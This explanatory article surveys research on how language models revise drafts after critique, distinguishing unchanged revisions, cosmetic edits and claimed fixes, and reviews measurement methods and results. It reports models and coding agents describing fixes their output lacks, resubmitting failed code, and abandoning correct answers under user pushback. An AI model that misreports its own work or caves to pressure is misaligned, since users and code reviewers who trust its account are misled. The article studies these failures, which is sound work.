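# Unchanged outputs, cosmetic edits and claimed fixes in language-model revisions

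## What are unchanged outputs, cosmetic edits and claimed fixes?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People who use chat and coding assistants, which run on these models, seldom treat the first output as final. The user or a second program points out a mistake and asks for another version, and the model writes a new one with the old text and the comments as input. Researchers call this self-correction or iterative refinement, among other names.

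A language model's revision is often better than the original, but it can also fail in three ways. In an *unchanged revision*, the new text is the same as the old. In a *cosmetic edit*, the wording changes but the mistake remains. In a *claimed fix*, the response describes a correction that the new text does not contain. These failures are easy to confuse because each leaves the user with the original problem, but a test that catches one can miss another.

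### The critique-and-revise procedure

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, describes three stages: an initial response, feedback on it, and refinement. The initial response is the *draft*. A *critique* is a written statement of what is wrong with the draft, and it can come from a person, the same model, another model, or a program such as a code interpreter. The model then produces a *revision*. Some set-ups skip the critique and ask for a better version, which the survey calls direct refinement.

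The cycle can run more than once. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) score whether a model solves a task within a fixed number of attempts, K. A *verifier*, a program that decides whether an output meets the requirement, checks each attempt. If the attempt fails, the next prompt by default contains the task, every earlier attempt and the feedback on each. The loop stops when an attempt passes or after K attempts.

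A revision often comes with a message about it. In a chat, the message and the revised text arrive in the same reply, so the reader has to separate them. In software development, they are already separate. A coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands) typically submits its work as a pull request, a proposal to merge changed code into a project, with a written description attached. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compares such descriptions with the code. It uses the term "phantom change" for a change that the description lists but the code lacks.

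### Three questions about a revision

A small example shows how the failures differ. It is adapted from *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, in which Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took good answers, had a model damage them with a minimal edit, and tested how often models could repair the damage.

A user wants to delete inactive accounts from a database. The draft gives the SQL command `DELETE FROM users`, which has no condition and so would delete every row in the table, including the active accounts. The critique supplies the missing condition, `WHERE status = 'inactive'`. Four possible revisions follow.

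| Revision | Did the text change? | Is the flagged problem gone? | Does a message state that it is gone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To clear out the old accounts, run `DELETE FROM users`." (same as the draft) | No | No | No | Unchanged revision |
| "Take a backup first. Then run `DELETE FROM users`, which clears the old accounts in one step." | Yes | No | No | Cosmetic edit |
| "I have added the condition, so only inactive accounts will go." Then the draft's sentence, word for word. | No | No | Yes | Unchanged revision with a claimed fix |
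| "I have added the missing condition. Run `DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'inactive'`." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Real fix |

An unchanged revision is identical or nearly identical to a faulty draft. A cosmetic edit changes the draft's wording but leaves the flagged problem in place. A claimed fix is a statement that the problem is gone when the output still contains it. No revision can be both unchanged and cosmetic, but a false claim can accompany either. For example, placing the message from the third row above the backup advice in the second row would produce a cosmetic edit with a claimed fix. How similar a revision must be to count as "nearly identical", and who decides whether the problem is gone, are measurement questions with several competing answers.

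A cosmetic edit can have some value. The backup advice makes this answer somewhat safer, but following the answer would still delete every account.

In one real task from Yen and colleagues, the model plays a side-hustle advisor with instructions to decline off-topic questions, and a user asks whether AI makes painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered the question, and the feedback was that it should have declined. Each revision kept the argument and changed only the recommended side hustle, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions, and all five attempts failed on the same criterion. In a subtler case, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly refused a request but gave a reason that the grading criteria did not accept. It reworded the refusal on every attempt but kept the same reason.

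One explanation for such edits is that models polish the whole text instead of finding the weak passage and fixing it, as a human editor would. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) offers some support from literary translation. When asked to refine a translation, DeepSeek-V3 changed between 10% and 29% of the words, depending on the language pair, and its uncertainty about a word in the first version was about as good as chance at predicting whether that word would change. Uncertainty is only a rough stand-in for error, though.

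A few complications come up as soon as anyone applies the three questions to real replies.

If a critique lists several problems, the second question needs an answer for each one. A revision can also fix the flagged problem but break something else, for example by adding the `WHERE` clause but misspelling the table name. Researchers call this a regression. It is a failed revision, but not one of the three kinds of failure defined here.

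Not every message about a revision claims a fix. *RbtAct* (2026), a study of replies to peer reviews of scientific papers, sorts the replies into five groups: a concrete revision already made, a specific plan to revise, a vague promise, a defence of the paper as it stands, and an attempt to shift the issue back to the reviewer. Only the first kind can be a claimed fix. "I will add the condition" is a promise, and a model that replies "the command is fine as written" about a faulty command makes a false claim about the draft but does not report a fix.

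Papers also use different terms. Don-Yehiya and colleagues told their annotators to label a reply a "superficial fix" if it acknowledges the feedback but its content stays the same or misses the requested result. Despite the name, this is closer to a claimed fix than to a cosmetic edit.

### When leaving the draft alone is right

The first row of the table would be the best answer if the task were different. If the user had asked how to empty a test table before reloading it, `DELETE FROM users` would be the right command and the critique would be mistaken. A model that repeated its draft would then have done well, especially if it explained why the condition does not belong there. Because the draft and revision are the same in both cases, comparing them cannot show on its own whether the model failed. We also need to know whether the draft was faulty.

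In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), a model wrote data science projects and had two chances to revise each one, given an execution report, feedback and scores. It changed no files in 35 of the 294 revision rounds. This may well be a bad result, but we can't tell from the count alone how many of those submissions had a fault worth fixing. Yen and colleagues also track exact resubmissions of code that has just failed its tests, where there clearly was a fault to fix.

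Some experiments test how a model responds to a mistaken critique. *Who Flips?* (2026) first has a model write an argument for a wrong option on a multiple-choice question, then asks it the question in a fresh session. It keeps only the items the model gets right, shows the model the argument, sometimes with a note that the model itself wrote it, and asks again. Since the first answer was correct, leaving it unchanged is always a success. The answer flip rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons.

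Models can easily abandon correct answers when a user objects. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and, in separate runs, replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!". Claude Sonnet 4.5 first answered 131 questions correctly. After "You are wrong!" it abandoned 93 of those answers and corrected only 11 of its errors. Gemini 3 Pro first answered 169 correctly, and after the same reply it abandoned 14 and also corrected 11. This is one small study from a company, and its models are no longer the newest. Still, it rules out the simplest remedy for unchanged revisions, making models edit whenever someone objects.

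### A specific critique, a bare "wrong" and a request to recheck

In all the database revisions above, the model had a precise description of the fault. Many studies give the model much less information, and their results do not carry over from one situation to another.

A *specific critique* identifies where the fault is and may explain how to repair it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied how much the feedback contained. Qwen3-8B, a small model, repaired 49% of the damaged answers when the prompt only asked for an improvement, about 60% when the feedback said only that the answer was wrong, 66% when it identified the problem, and 81% when it explained the repair. A larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, had less room to improve and went from 86% to 96%. However, the researchers tested the weaker forms of feedback on a smaller sample. A third model, o3, also wrote the original answers, and Gemini 3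 Flash put in the errors that it and Qwen then had to repair, so neither model was revising its own ordinary first drafts.

A *bare "wrong"* is feedback that an answer is wrong, with no explanation. It is reliable if it comes from a verifier but may be false if it comes from a user, and the model often cannot tell which. Even when true, it may not help. On a set of specialist-knowledge tasks, Yen and colleagues measured how often a later attempt met requirements that the model had initially failed. The rate was 34% when the model was told only that it had failed, 37% when it started afresh with no feedback, and 74% when it received critiques written with the grading criteria in view. On coding tasks, a bare failure notice helped at least one model, raising Sonnet 4.6's success rate by 17 to 26 points over independent attempts. The researchers attribute this to the model's ability to work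 out why its code had failed.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) makes a related distinction, for short factual questions, between objecting to an answer and suggesting a different one. Saying "I think that's wrong" made answers unstable without moving them towards the truth. Supplying the correct answer repaired many errors, but supplying a plausible wrong one spoiled many correct answers, so a specific critique can strongly influence an answer whether or not the critique is true. The finding may not extend to long drafts, because most of the models were small open-weight ones and a short answer leaves little to reason about.

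The third situation is a *request to recheck*, such as "Are you sure?" or "Think again". The user gives no verdict, so any improvement has to come from the model itself. Such self-correction without feedback has a poor record. In *RefineBench* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B's pass rate over five attempts went from 4.7% to 4.6% when it had to find the faults unaided, and from 4.7% to 69.7% with guidance on what to fix. It also improved a great deal when it had the complete grading checklist but no critique, which suggests that its main difficulty was finding the faults. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) argues that a recheck prompt supplies no information that conflicts with the first answer, and the model in effect generates an answer again.

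The wording of a recheck prompt can determine the result. Tran found that one model kept 79 of 81 persistent errors when asked again, but the basic prompt told it not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, which is close to telling it to keep the draft.

Experiments do not always separate telling a model it is wrong from asking it to recheck. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines SycEval, a benchmark for sycophancy (the tendency of models to go along with the user), in which one follow-up reads "I think you are wrong are you sure?". This prompt does both, so a changed answer could be a response to either. Models can respond differently to the two. In the study by Saadat and Nemzer, GPT-5.2 gave up 72 correct answers after "Are you sure?" and 30 after "You are wrong!", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with 9 and 93. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn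 Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) tested each follow-up separately over nine further turns. GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell by at most 6 points under "Think again", 5 under "Are you sure?" and 12 under "You are wrong".

### Why the failures matter

The most obvious danger is that a person accepts the reply without reading it closely. A user who sees "I have added the condition" has less reason to inspect the command, which still deletes the whole table. Gong and colleagues note that people who review agents' code have to rely on the descriptions that come with it. In their data, project maintainers rejected most of the 406 pull requests whose descriptions matched the code poorly, but merged 115 (28%). Some of those descriptions left things out rather than making false claims.

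Revisions are also used as training examples, and a second model often acts as judge, choosing the better of two. Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied pairs of revisions from real conversations in which, by their automated check, only one revision addressed the user's complaint. When the larger model wrote the revisions, the judge preferred the one that addressed the complaint in only 34% of pairs. They did no training, but a developer who relied on such a judge would often reward polished revisions that left the complaint unaddressed.

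## How do researchers tell a real change from one that only looks like it?

A person can sort the four database revisions by reading them, but a study with thousands of revisions needs an automatic test. Of the several that researchers use, the weakest only compare the revision with the draft. In the strongest, researchers plant an error in a good answer and run the revision twice, once with the critique and once without.

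### Comparing the texts

An exact-match test checks whether the revision is identical to the draft. It works for the resubmitted code that Yen and colleagues counted, since that code had already failed its tests. But it undercounts revisions that make no real change. If a model returns the same program with one extra blank line, the exact-match test counts it as changed.

Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the part of the output that matters, but they have to pick the right part. *From Outcomes to Components* (2026) had three models repair faults in traffic-demand data and then gave them a score for the first attempt. All 12 revisions kept the same targets, so comparing targets alone would suggest that nothing had changed. Yet five of the revisions recovered more than the first attempt had, presumably because the model changed the correction but not its location.

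A comparison can also be too coarse to show whether a problem was fixed. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, graders scored 3,564 rubric items below the maximum, and in 76% of those cases the writer model then changed the file that the item concerned. The author takes this as a sign that writers act on feedback. That may be true, but a file counts as changed even if the writer only edits a chart title and leaves the criticised paragraph in place.

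The *edit distance ratio* measures how much of the text changed. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. (Tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, can take the place of characters.) Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, divide this number by the combined length of the two responses:

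edit distance ratio = edit distance / (length of draft + length of revision)

A revision identical to the original scores 0. Two texts of equal length with no characters in common score 0.5, because every character needs a substitution and the number of edits is divided by the combined length of both texts.

Suppose the database draft is a 600-character answer containing `DELETE FROM users`. The missing condition, `WHERE status = 'inactive'`, is 26 characters long with the space before it. Adding it takes 26 insertions and makes the answer 626 characters long, so the ratio is 26/1,226, or about 0.02. If the model instead rewords the entire answer but keeps the dangerous command, and this takes 400 edits without changing the length, the ratio is 400/1,200, or about 0.33. The reworded answer still deletes every account, but its ratio is almost 16 times as high as that of the revision that fixes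 the problem.

The score also depends on how much text surrounds the repair. If the draft had been only the 17-character command, the same repair would score 26/60, or 0.43. Some repairs are even smaller. In one example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a fault changes `is_admin == True` to `is_admin == False`, so that an installation goes ahead only for people who are not administrators. Changing it back takes four edits, a ratio of about 0.003 in a 600-character answer.

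Any cut-off for "nearly identical" can also catch complete repairs. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) treats a ratio of 0.05 or less as a minimal change, which would include both of the complete repairs in the 600-character answers. The paper avoids this problem by applying the cut-off only to second responses known to be wrong. The ratio then separates models that barely change a faulty draft from models that rewrite it and still fail, and studies of training have used it for this purpose.

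Researchers can also combine quality and edit size into one number. For machine translation, *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) divides the gain in an automatic quality score by the rate of edits between the old and new translations. A small edit with a real gain scores high, while a large rewrite that improves nothing scores about zero. The median for changed sentences was between 0.002 and 0.005, depending on the setting, so the typical changed sentence gained very little. But only the quality score measures whether the translation got better, so no threshold on edit size can establish a fix.

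### Checking correctness before and after

Researchers can get the missing information by running a verifier on both the draft and the revision. Each item then stays correct, goes from correct to incorrect, goes from incorrect to correct, or stays incorrect. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted these four outcomes for open-weight models that were told to revise but given no feedback. The three cases below use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

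| Model and task | Stayed correct | Correct to incorrect | Incorrect to correct | Stayed incorrect | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 186 | 44 | 381 | 708 | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 2,762 | 159 | 122 | 227 | −1.1 points |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 2,767 | 40 | 96 | 367 | +1.7 points |

Zhang turns the counts into two rates. The recovery rate is the share of incorrect drafts that the revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of correct drafts that it makes incorrect. The two Llama models have the same recovery rate, 35.0%. The smaller one has a higher harm rate, 19.1% against 5.4%, but still comes out far ahead.

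The reason is that the smaller model had few correct answers to lose. If *a* is the accuracy of the drafts, *r* the recovery rate and *h* the harm rate, then

net change = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *h*

Llama-3.1-8B began with 17.4% of its answers correct, so the recovery rate applied to most items. Llama-3.1-70B began with 89.3% correct, and a small harm rate on its many correct answers outweighed a good recovery rate on its few wrong ones. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) rearranges the same identity to show that revision helps only if *r* is greater than *h* × *a*/(1 − *a*). The value of *a*/(1 − *a*) is 3 when 75% of the drafts are correct and 19 when 95% are. For Llama-3.1-70B it is about 8.4, so the model needed a recovery rate of nearly 46% to break even.

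I would be careful with the 25.5-point gain, though.

A starting score of 17.4% is very low for school mathematics, and some of the gain may come from a weak first prompt. Kumar and colleagues criticize earlier work on self-correction for using poor initial prompts, which left a lot of room for apparent improvement.

Many papers publish only the accuracy before and after revision, which shows the net change but not how many wrong answers were fixed and how many correct ones were broken. Reitich works through an older result in which GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of checking its own work. Those totals are consistent with the model fixing none of its nine errors and breaking eight correct answers, or fixing all nine and breaking 17.

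A net change near zero can arise in very different ways. In Zhang's data, Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 correct answers on GSM8K to 1,216 because it repaired 27 and broke 31. OLMo-3-7B stayed at 533 because no answer changed between correct and incorrect, although 786 of its drafts were wrong. The experimental procedure partly explains this. The model had to reply KEEP or CHANGE, and the software kept the draft when it found no clear decision. That default accounts for 432 of the 1,301 answers kept. Someone who saw only the final answers might assume the model had chosen to keep all of them.

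Papers also use different denominators. Kumar and colleagues report fixed and broken answers as shares of all problems. By that measure, Gemini 1.5 Flash fixed 4.6% and broke 15.8% on a mathematics benchmark before they trained it to self-correct. Zhang and Reitich count fixes as a share of the answers that were wrong at first, and breaks as a share of those that were right. Counted that way, the same model fixed about 10% of its wrong answers and broke about 30% of its right ones.

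In transition rates, the "stayed incorrect" group mixes unchanged revisions, cosmetic edits and substantive changes that led to a new wrong answer, so researchers need to compare the original and revised text to separate them. A revision can also fix the flagged bug while the program still fails its tests because of another one.

Lucky guesses are also a problem when a question has few possible answers. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* points out that on a four-option question, a model that drops a wrong answer and picks at random among the other three will be right 33.3% of the time. On a yes-or-no benchmark such as BoolQ, switching a wrong answer always makes it correct, so the recovery rate measures how readily the model switches as much as its ability to find errors.

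### Planting an error

If researchers damage a good answer themselves, they know where the fault is and what would repair it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues started from 500 difficult user requests, mostly about code and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash damage the answer to each one in four ways, which gave 2,000 cases:

- a causal claim turned backwards, so that raising interest rates causes high inflation instead of responding to it;
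- a crucial detail left out, as with the `WHERE` condition;
- a key name swapped for a related wrong one, such as numpy for pandas, two Python libraries;
- a logical relation reversed, as in the administrator check.

Gemini had to keep the text fluent while altering it. It also logged its changes and wrote short, casual user messages about the fault, such as "You forgot to import json." A revision then counts as a repair if it makes the change requested in the most explicit message.

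The researchers added 1,000 cases from real conversations and used the users' own complaints as feedback. They removed complaints that reflected personal taste, because a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe does not show that the original recipe was wrong. These cases are closer to ordinary use, but they have no answer key, because a complaint such as "that is incorrect" does not include the correct answer.

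Some planted errors are not errors, and penalizing a model for not repairing them makes it look worse than it is. When people checked 64 of the damaged code and mathematics answers, they agreed that 92% were now wrong. The figure for 32 creative-writing answers was only 59%, and the researchers left creative writing out of their main results. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) also planted errors, in scientific papers. Of 40 planted errors that were inspected, 33 were valid, two were not errors and five were ambiguous.

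Strong drafts with a single small fault are also unusual. In an ordinary bad draft, the mistake may run through the whole argument, and fixing it may take much more than restoring a missing clause.

### Revising without the critique

A model that repairs a fault after a critique might have repaired it anyway. To check, researchers also ask the same model to improve the same draft without showing it the critique. The difference between the repair rates with and without the critique is the critique's effect.

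| Revising model | Cases | Repaired without feedback | Repaired with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (larger) | Planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 9.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash (larger) | Real conversations | 70% | 89% | 19 points |
| Qwen3-8B (smaller) | Planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% | 35.2 points |
| Qwen3-8B (smaller) | Real conversations | 26% | 53% | 27 points |

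These figures are from the main text of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' paper. Its tables give 49.2% and 80.8% for the smaller model on planted errors, and the rounded numbers in the previous section come from those tables. The discrepancy matters little to the argument because the gap is over 30 points either way.

The larger model repaired 95.6% of the damaged answers with feedback and 86.3% without it, so feedback was responsible for 9.3 points. Without the control, the whole 95.6% would seem to be due to feedback. Feedback still had a large effect on the answers the model didn't repair on its own, cutting the share left unrepaired from 13.7% to 4.4%.

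A fair control also needs the same resources as the condition it is compared with. In the data science study, the writer models that revised without feedback had the same extra time and tool calls as those that revised with it. Excluding the weakest writer, Claude Haiku 4.5, the models averaged 74% without feedback and 78% with it. In another condition, the models had the whole budget at once and no revision rounds, and four of the seven came within three points of their final score with feedback. Much of the apparent benefit of feedback therefore came from more working time. The four-point difference is also about as large as the variation in one grader's marks when it scored the same submission three times. Averaging over many runs reduces that noise, but the study's author estimates that about half of the round-to-round difference falls within it.

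For code, revision can also be compared with discarding the draft and trying again. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested small code models on 290 cases where none of eight earlier attempts had passed. Each condition allowed four more attempts, and a case counted as solved if one of them passed both the visible and the hidden tests.

One condition added a placebo, generic bullet points in the same format as real feedback, to check whether extra text alone would help. Models solved 26 cases when shown their failed code with facts from running it, 11 when shown the code with the placebo, and 8 when shown the code alone. So the content of the feedback seemed to matter. But fresh attempts with no feedback also solved 26. İşcan warns that this tie does not prove the two methods equivalent, and that the placebo result changed direction in a small separate sample. The models had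 at most 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than current commercial systems, so the numbers may not carry over. The design is still useful for larger models, since a study that compared feedback only with retries from the failed code alone would have missed the tie.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) uses a different control, the failures that the model did not see. It analyses logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents revise their own code after a failed task. The system picks the task at random from an agent's failures, so if the feedback guides the revision, the new agent should solve that task more often than the other tasks the original agent failed. Across 145 revisions, the new agents solved the chosen task 8.3% of the time and the other failed tasks 11.6% of the time, so there was no detectable advantage for the chosen task.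 The system's best score did rise over time, but the paper's simulations show that keeping the best of many undirected changes could produce a similar rise.

The feedback may still have been useful, because an edit that removes a cause common to all the failures would help every task equally and show no advantage for the chosen one. In a separate experiment, He compared feedback on the target failure with feedback on a different failure in the same category. The target feedback raised Qwen3-4B's repair rate by 20 points and Phi-4-mini's by 7, though the increase for Phi-4-mini was not statistically significant.

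### When a model does the checking

Most prose has no test suite, so researchers usually use a second model to judge whether a revision worked. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro in two ways and got very different results.

In the first, the resolution check, the judge saw the conversation, the revision and the feedback, and had to decide whether the revision addressed that feedback. All the repair rates above come from this check. To test it, people labelled samples of the same revisions, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

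κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, in *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a study of whether models can predict the edits that users will request, a judge and a person agreed on 93 of 100 pairs. The judge had accepted half, so chance agreement was 50%, and kappa was (0.93 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.86.

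The resolution check reached a kappa of 0.81 on planted errors, which is good, but only 0.24 on real conversations, about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. If two raters each approve 90% of revisions, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so a kappa of 0.24 would mean about 86% raw agreement. Still, the sample had only 63 usable items, and the repair rates for real conversations deserve much less trust than those for planted errors.

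In the second use, the judge compared the two revisions side by side, without seeing the feedback, and chose the better one. The researchers looked at cases where, according to the resolution check, only the revision written with feedback had solved the problem. Of the 205 such cases from the larger model's revisions of planted errors, the judge chose the repaired answer in 54.6% and the unrepaired one in 39.0%, and called the rest ties. The 34% reported earlier for real conversations came from 215 such cases. The judge chose the repaired answer more often among the smaller model's revisions, in about 81% of cases for planted errors and 54% for real conversations.

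The low figure for real conversations may partly reflect mistakes in the resolution check rather than the judge's own. The check decided which revision should have won, and people often disagreed with it on this data. The 54.6% result is firmer evidence, and it is still poor.

The judge could recognise these faults when almost nothing else differed between the two answers. It preferred an original answer to its damaged copy at least 96% of the time. Its accuracy dropped when the answers also differed in wording and layout. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this partly to style. They classified revisions written without feedback as having more stylistic changes and fewer changes of substance. Style also affected judgments in *Judging the Judges* (2026), where four of five model judges preferred text with markdown formatting in 73% to 97% of pairs with identical content, while two people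 preferred it 57% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that gave code 4 out of 5 and praised it as defensive, even though the code's error handling destroyed the error information.

Style may not fully explain judges' errors, because a judge also seems to struggle with faults it could not have found when revising. Gemini 3 Flash, judging the smaller model's revisions, chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to repair the fault unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. Evaluations should therefore give the judge the critique and ask about that specific problem, instead of asking which answer is better.

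None of these methods detects a claimed fix. The closest is the "superficial fix" rule that Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave their annotators. The annotators answered only "Yes" or "No", though, and "No" also covered revisions that ignored the feedback, met only part of it or broke something else, so the labels do not show how often each problem occurred. The revision prompt also told the models not to mention that they were revising, so false claims were unlikely. To find false claims, researchers have to compare the message with the output, as Gong and colleagues did for pull requests.

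## How often do models leave a flagged problem in place after a critique?

Studies report very different rates of unfixed problems, partly because some count revisions and others count tasks. Suppose a model gets up to five attempts at each of ten programming tasks. It fails all ten at first, repairs nine on the second attempt and never repairs the tenth. One task in ten still has its fault at the end. But the model made 13 revisions, one for each of the nine repaired tasks and four for the tenth, and four of those revisions (31%) left the fault in place.

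Yen and colleagues counted both by running 16 models on seven benchmarks (sets of test tasks) covering code, instruction following, medical questions, research reports and reasoning from supplied documents. In most runs a model had up to five attempts, and it revised an attempt only if that attempt had failed.

### Failed code sent back unchanged

The coding tasks come from *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (2024), in which a model solves a simple problem and then a harder one that reuses the first solution. Qwen3 Coder Flash exactly repeated the code that had just failed in 48% of its revised attempts, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

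The models that resubmitted failed code also benefited less from feedback. The table shows their resubmission rates and their results on HumanEval Pro, first with five separate attempts and no feedback, then with five successive attempts and details of the failed tests.

| Model | Revisions identical to the attempt before | Tasks solved, separate attempts | Tasks solved, with test details |
|---|---|---|---|
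| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 35.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 25.0% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 6% | 34.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 48% | 32.5% | 45.8% |

The four models were within 11 points of each other without feedback, but with feedback the gap between the best and worst was almost 52 points. Four models are too few to establish that resubmission caused this gap, and DeepSeek V3.2 gained much less than the top two even though it rarely resubmitted anything.

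In one run, the task was to check whether an account's running balance ever goes negative, and then to do the same for several accounts. The tests called a function named `any_account_below_zero`. The prompt never mentioned that name, but the feedback included it in the failed call. Sonnet 4.6 renamed its function and passed on the second attempt. Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its first program unchanged on its second and third attempts. On its fourth, it described the mismatch as "a copy-paste error in the main problem header" but kept the old name and added an indentation error. On its fifth, it submitted the first program again.

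Three of those four revisions were copies of the first program, but only two were identical to the attempt immediately before them. The 48% counts only repeats of the immediately preceding attempt, so a model that alternated between two failing programs would score zero. The figure therefore probably understates how often Qwen3 Coder Flash went back to code that had already failed.

The 48% is also a rough figure. The main coding comparisons use only 45 tasks from one benchmark and 40 from the other. Yen and colleagues dropped 15 of the original 100 because their tests called a function that the prompt never named, as in the example above. Each model's rate is an average over six runs, three per benchmark. A task that stays broken contributes up to four revisions, while one that is quickly repaired contributes only one, so the 48% doesn't mean that Qwen gave up on half its tasks.

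The paper doesn't state which kind of feedback these six runs used. Each model had three runs per benchmark with test details and three with only a notice that the code had failed, so six runs suggest a single kind of feedback. Test details are more likely, because the worked example that the paper links to the resubmission figure used them. If the runs used bare notices, the 48% would be much more forgivable, because the model wouldn't have been told what was wrong with its code.

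### Revisions that change the text but miss the request

Yen and colleagues wanted to count reworded answers that keep the same fault. They read 31 runs by hand and collected 14 revisions that failed to address the feedback. They used these to write instructions for Claude Opus 5.5, which then labelled revisions from other tasks. It listed each change the feedback called for and judged whether the new attempt made it fully, partly or not at all.

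Of 842 revisions, 186 (22%) met none of the requests, 367 (44%) met all of them, and the other 289 (34%) met at least one fully or in part. More than half therefore left some flagged problem at least partly in place. The 22% is higher than the rate of cosmetic edits because it also includes resubmitted code and genuine repair attempts that failed.

Two of the hand-picked examples are the cosmetic edits described earlier. In one, GPT-5.2, acting as a side-hustle advisor, swapped its suggestions but never declined the off-topic question. This task comes from *AdvancedIF* (2025), an instruction-following benchmark for which human experts wrote the prompts and grading criteria. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback on this task, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth. A model could evidently use this kind of feedback, though Gemini was revising a different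 first answer.

In the other example, DeepSeek V4 Pro played a strength-training coach for women aged 18 to 70. A 20-year-old who plays on a men's netball team asked for a chest training plan. The model rightly refused, but the grading criteria required it to give the user's gender as the reason. Every revision changed the wording but still cited the netball team. This case is less damning than the first because a reader could infer the user's gender from the team. The critic in this run also gave its feedback as probing questions, so DeepSeek may have had only a hint about what was missing.

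The 22/34/44 split rests on labels that Claude Opus, not a person, gave to 842 revisions. Claude Sonnet independently labelled a sample of 165 and chose the same category for 80% of them (kappa 0.73), but kappa was only 0.53 on the document-reasoning tasks. Both labellers are Claude models, as are three of the models they assessed. The researchers hid each model's identity and required the labeller to quote its evidence. All 2,029 quotations appeared word for word in the revisions, so the labeller didn't invent them, but it may still have misjudged them. The model judge that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used agreed well with people on planted errors but poorly on real complaints, so agreement between two models is limited evidence that the labels are correct.

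The split also depends on the mixture of tasks and models, and the 22% is not a rate for any one model. The original sample had 1,035 revisions, about a third of them from the four coding models in the table above. The researchers removed 62 revisions because the coding tasks were defective and another 131, about an eighth of the sample, because the feedback contained no valid request, for example when a test contradicted the prompt.

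Meeting every request did not guarantee success either, since a revision can break something that was right. In one task, GPT-5.2 reviewed a podcast for ethical problems under 18 requirements. Its first attempt failed four, and later ones failed three, two and one. The fifth fixed the last problem, about damaging generalizations, but proposed rewrites for content that the model should have escalated to someone else. This broke a requirement that the fourth attempt had met, and the run ended in failure.

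Revisions of research reports show a similar pattern, but with far fewer ignored requests. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five deep research agents, systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. Each content critique concerned one thing that the report lacked. The agents fully added it in 90% to 94% of cases, but they worsened or dropped 24% to 39% of the points that the previous version had covered. The high success rate is plausible because adding a missing topic is easier than changing a decision that affects the whole answer, and the agents had only one request at a time.

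### Critics who know the grading criteria

Most of the document-reasoning tasks in Yen and colleagues' study come from *CL-bench* (2026). Its domain-knowledge section has 663 tasks, each requiring the model to apply information from long source material. Tasks have 16.7 grading criteria on average, and Yen and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the answer met all of them.

That standard doesn't count partial progress, so they also measured *criterion repair*, the share of the initially failed criteria that a model's best attempt met. In the first column below, the model made independent attempts without feedback. In the other two, it saw its earlier answers with critiques, and the critic had the grading criteria in only one of them.

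| Model | Independent attempts | Critic without the criteria | Critic with the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.2% | 26.0% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.1% | 44.0% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8% | 42.0% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.4% | 37.4% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 37.9% | 30.7% | 72.2% |
| All five | 36.5% | 36.8% | 73.8% |

Overall, critiques from a critic that didn't know the criteria helped no more than starting again. They seemed to help DeepSeek and Gemini and hurt Claude and Qwen, but with 30 tasks per model and one run per condition, some of that variation is probably noise. A critic that knew the criteria doubled the repair rate, with a large improvement for every model.

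In the last column, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 acted as their own critics and had the two highest repair rates, so an outside reviewer was not necessary. They did need information about what the answer lacked. The result is therefore relevant to a user who knows exactly what they want and can say it. It is less encouraging for an automatic reviewer that has to work out the requirements itself, which is the condition in the middle column.

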